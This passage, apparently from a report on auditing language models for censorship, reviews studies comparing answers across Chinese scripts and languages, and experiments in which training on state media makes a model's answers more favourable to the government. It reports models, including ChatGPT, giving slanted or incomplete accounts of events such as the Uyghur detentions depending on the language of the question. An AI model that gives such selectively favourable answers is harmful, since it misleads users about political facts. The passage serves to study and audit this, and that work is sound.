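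Regular monitoring could also improve comparisons of models before and after a new law. Pan and Xu had to compare models from different developers. With regular monitoring, researchers can compare successive versions of the same model, and use models not subject to the law to estimate what would have happened without it.

### When the answer changes without a refusal

Censorship can affect a model even if its developer has not restricted it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt tested seven Western models for this in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by asking the same questions in two Chinese scripts. People in mainland China mainly use Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. The wording is otherwise the same, so the comparison avoids most translation problems.

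When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, it mentioned "tense relations" with Han people, but when they asked in Traditional Chinese, it described mass detention and genocide. Both replies answered the question, so counting refusals would not reveal the difference.

Across the study, the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified Chinese (7,850 times), the opposite of what one might expect. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference. Sexual terms produced more refusals than any other category. The researchers had decided to treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship, which makes this part of the study weak.

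They also trained a classifier to label whether an answer reads more like the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike or like Chinese Wikipedia. It labeled four models' answers as closer to censored text more often in Simplified Chinese. For one of the four, Llama 3.2, random nouns with no political meaning also produced a significant difference, so its result may come from the script rather than censorship. The other three showed no such difference on the nouns, which makes their results more convincing.

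However, the nouns are poor controls for recall, because the suspect subjects included 500 people chosen at random from a database of political prisoners, many of whom are probably obscure. An auditor would need to compare these prisoners with equally obscure people who are not political prisoners, and estimate each person's exposure in each script.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state media more directly in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. They continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) also reports that state media had a stronger effect than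 other Chinese text. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers.

Commercial models show the pattern this would produce. Nine people compared models' answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75.3 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and such countries differ in many other ways. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same patterns.

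This influence can come from text that a developer collected without intending to favour a government. In that case it isn't suppression by the developer, and it may leave no gap in abstention. The model's recall could also look normal. It could correctly answer when a protest took place and who led it, but still describe the protest much as state media did.

An auditor can look for this by listing the main facts about an event, checking which ones the model includes in an open-ended answer, and then asking directly about each missing fact. If, when asked, the model states that the police killed protesters, but it usually leaves this out of a general account, it can recall the fact. The auditor should then run the same test on protests in other countries, because any short summary leaves out some facts the model knows.
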